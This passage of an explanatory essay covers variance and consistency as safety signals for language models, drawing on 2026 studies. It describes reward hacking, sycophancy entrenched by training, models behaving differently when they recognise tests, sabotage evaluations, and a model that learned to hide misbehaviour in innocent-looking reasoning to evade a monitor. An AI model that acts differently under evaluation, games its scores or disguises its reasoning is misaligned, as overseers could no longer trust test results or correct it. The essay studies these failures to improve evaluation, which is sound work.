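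A simpler form of consistency training shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a model so that its new failure rate on each prompt equals the probability that most of five sampled answers would have been failures. After one round of training, a 30% failure rate on one prompt falls to 16%, and a 70% failure rate on another rises to 84%. After a second round, the rates are 3% and 97%. The average failure rate across the two prompts is still 50%, but their average variance has fallen from 0.21 to 0.03.

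Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already misbehaves. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking* means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.
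- *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrowly harmful examples.
- A model with *spurious correlations* relies on accidental patterns in its training data.
- The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

Five of the methods train the model on its own selected or revised answers, and the other two are ACT and BCT.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
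|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The two methods that reduced sycophancy at Google DeepMind increased it here because these models were already sycophantic on the plain prompts, so they supplied bad examples for their own training. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training removes brittle misbehaviour but strengthens stable misbehaviour. In support, they found that the sycophantic training answers followed a rigid pattern, while the reward-hacking answers varied much more.

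The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Training models on a single answer of their own, with no selection for consistency, reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs and reward hacking in 70%, so much of the benefit may come from any further training of this kind. But the single-answer training did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that selecting or revising the answers caused the harm. The increase in sycophancy was large in the base versions of Llama 3.1 (19.8 points) and close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions, so finished assistants may be less prone to it.

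After consistency training, the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals. Still, a developer who uses consistency training to make a model's behaviour steadier has reason to retest its refusals.

### Steady behaviour during tests

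A model's answers can also stay steady while the model changes internally. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked questions that tested, for example, whether the model would seek resources it didn't need or accept being stopped. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers stayed as good as those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but its internal states shifted steadily as that share rose. With reasoning turned off, its answers also worsened steadily. An evaluator who sampled only with reasoning on, the default setting, could have collected thousands of answers without seeing the change.

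A harder case is a model that recognises tests. UK AISI uses the term *evaluation awareness* for a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests whenever it recognises a test and complies otherwise. If it recognises a test prompt in nine runs out of ten, 100 samples will include about ten harmful answers, and the variation will expose the problem. If it recognises the prompt every time, all 100 samples will be refusals, and the warning will disappear even though the model is no safer. If it also never mistakes real requests for tests, it will comply with every harmful one, so its answers in real use won't vary either.

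Models have some of the ability this requires. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal for being under evaluation in the hidden states of Olmo models. The signal was present in the base models, grew during supervised fine-tuning and remained stable afterwards. They also found that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes, so a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it.

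Laboratories and government testers now treat models' ability to recognise tests as a limit on their own results. UK AISI tested recent Claude models for sabotage of safety research, and cautioned in 2026 that it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulate a research assistant's work inside an AI company, and measure both sabotage and the ability to tell such tests from real use. Anthropic replayed in simulation a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates the company called concerning. These lower rates are hard to interpret if the newer models are also better at recognising simulations.

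It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in practice. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In Kaplan's own data, drift was no lower on the questions that looked most like tests. But Kaplan also describes a model, studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that had learned to cheat in coding tasks. After further safety training on chat prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. The similarity between the chat tests and the safety training could explain this result without deliberate deception.

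### What happens when developers optimise the score

If developers have to show low variation before they release a model, they will probably start to optimise for it. Mild optimisation does little damage. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models and releases the one with the least variation. If the variation scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 with true robustness, the released model will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than average on variation and about 0.9 better on robustness. Robustness still improves, but the score overstates the gain by a factor of about two.

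Training directly on the score is riskier because it can change the correlation between variation and fragility. Variation falls if a model learns firmer refusals, but also if it memorises the usual test prompts, sharpens all its output probabilities or starts complying every time. Reducing the temperature also lowers variation, without any training. Optimisation favours whichever change is easiest, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

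Something similar has happened with another safety signal, a model's written reasoning. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model during training whenever a monitor detected signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent. To keep variation useful as a warning, developers would have to leave it out of the training objective and measure it on prompts not used to train or select the model.

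A model that fails every time gets a perfect score on variance. A target for the failure rate would encourage some of the same tricks as a target for variance, such as memorising the test prompts, but a model could only get a perfect score by never failing the test.
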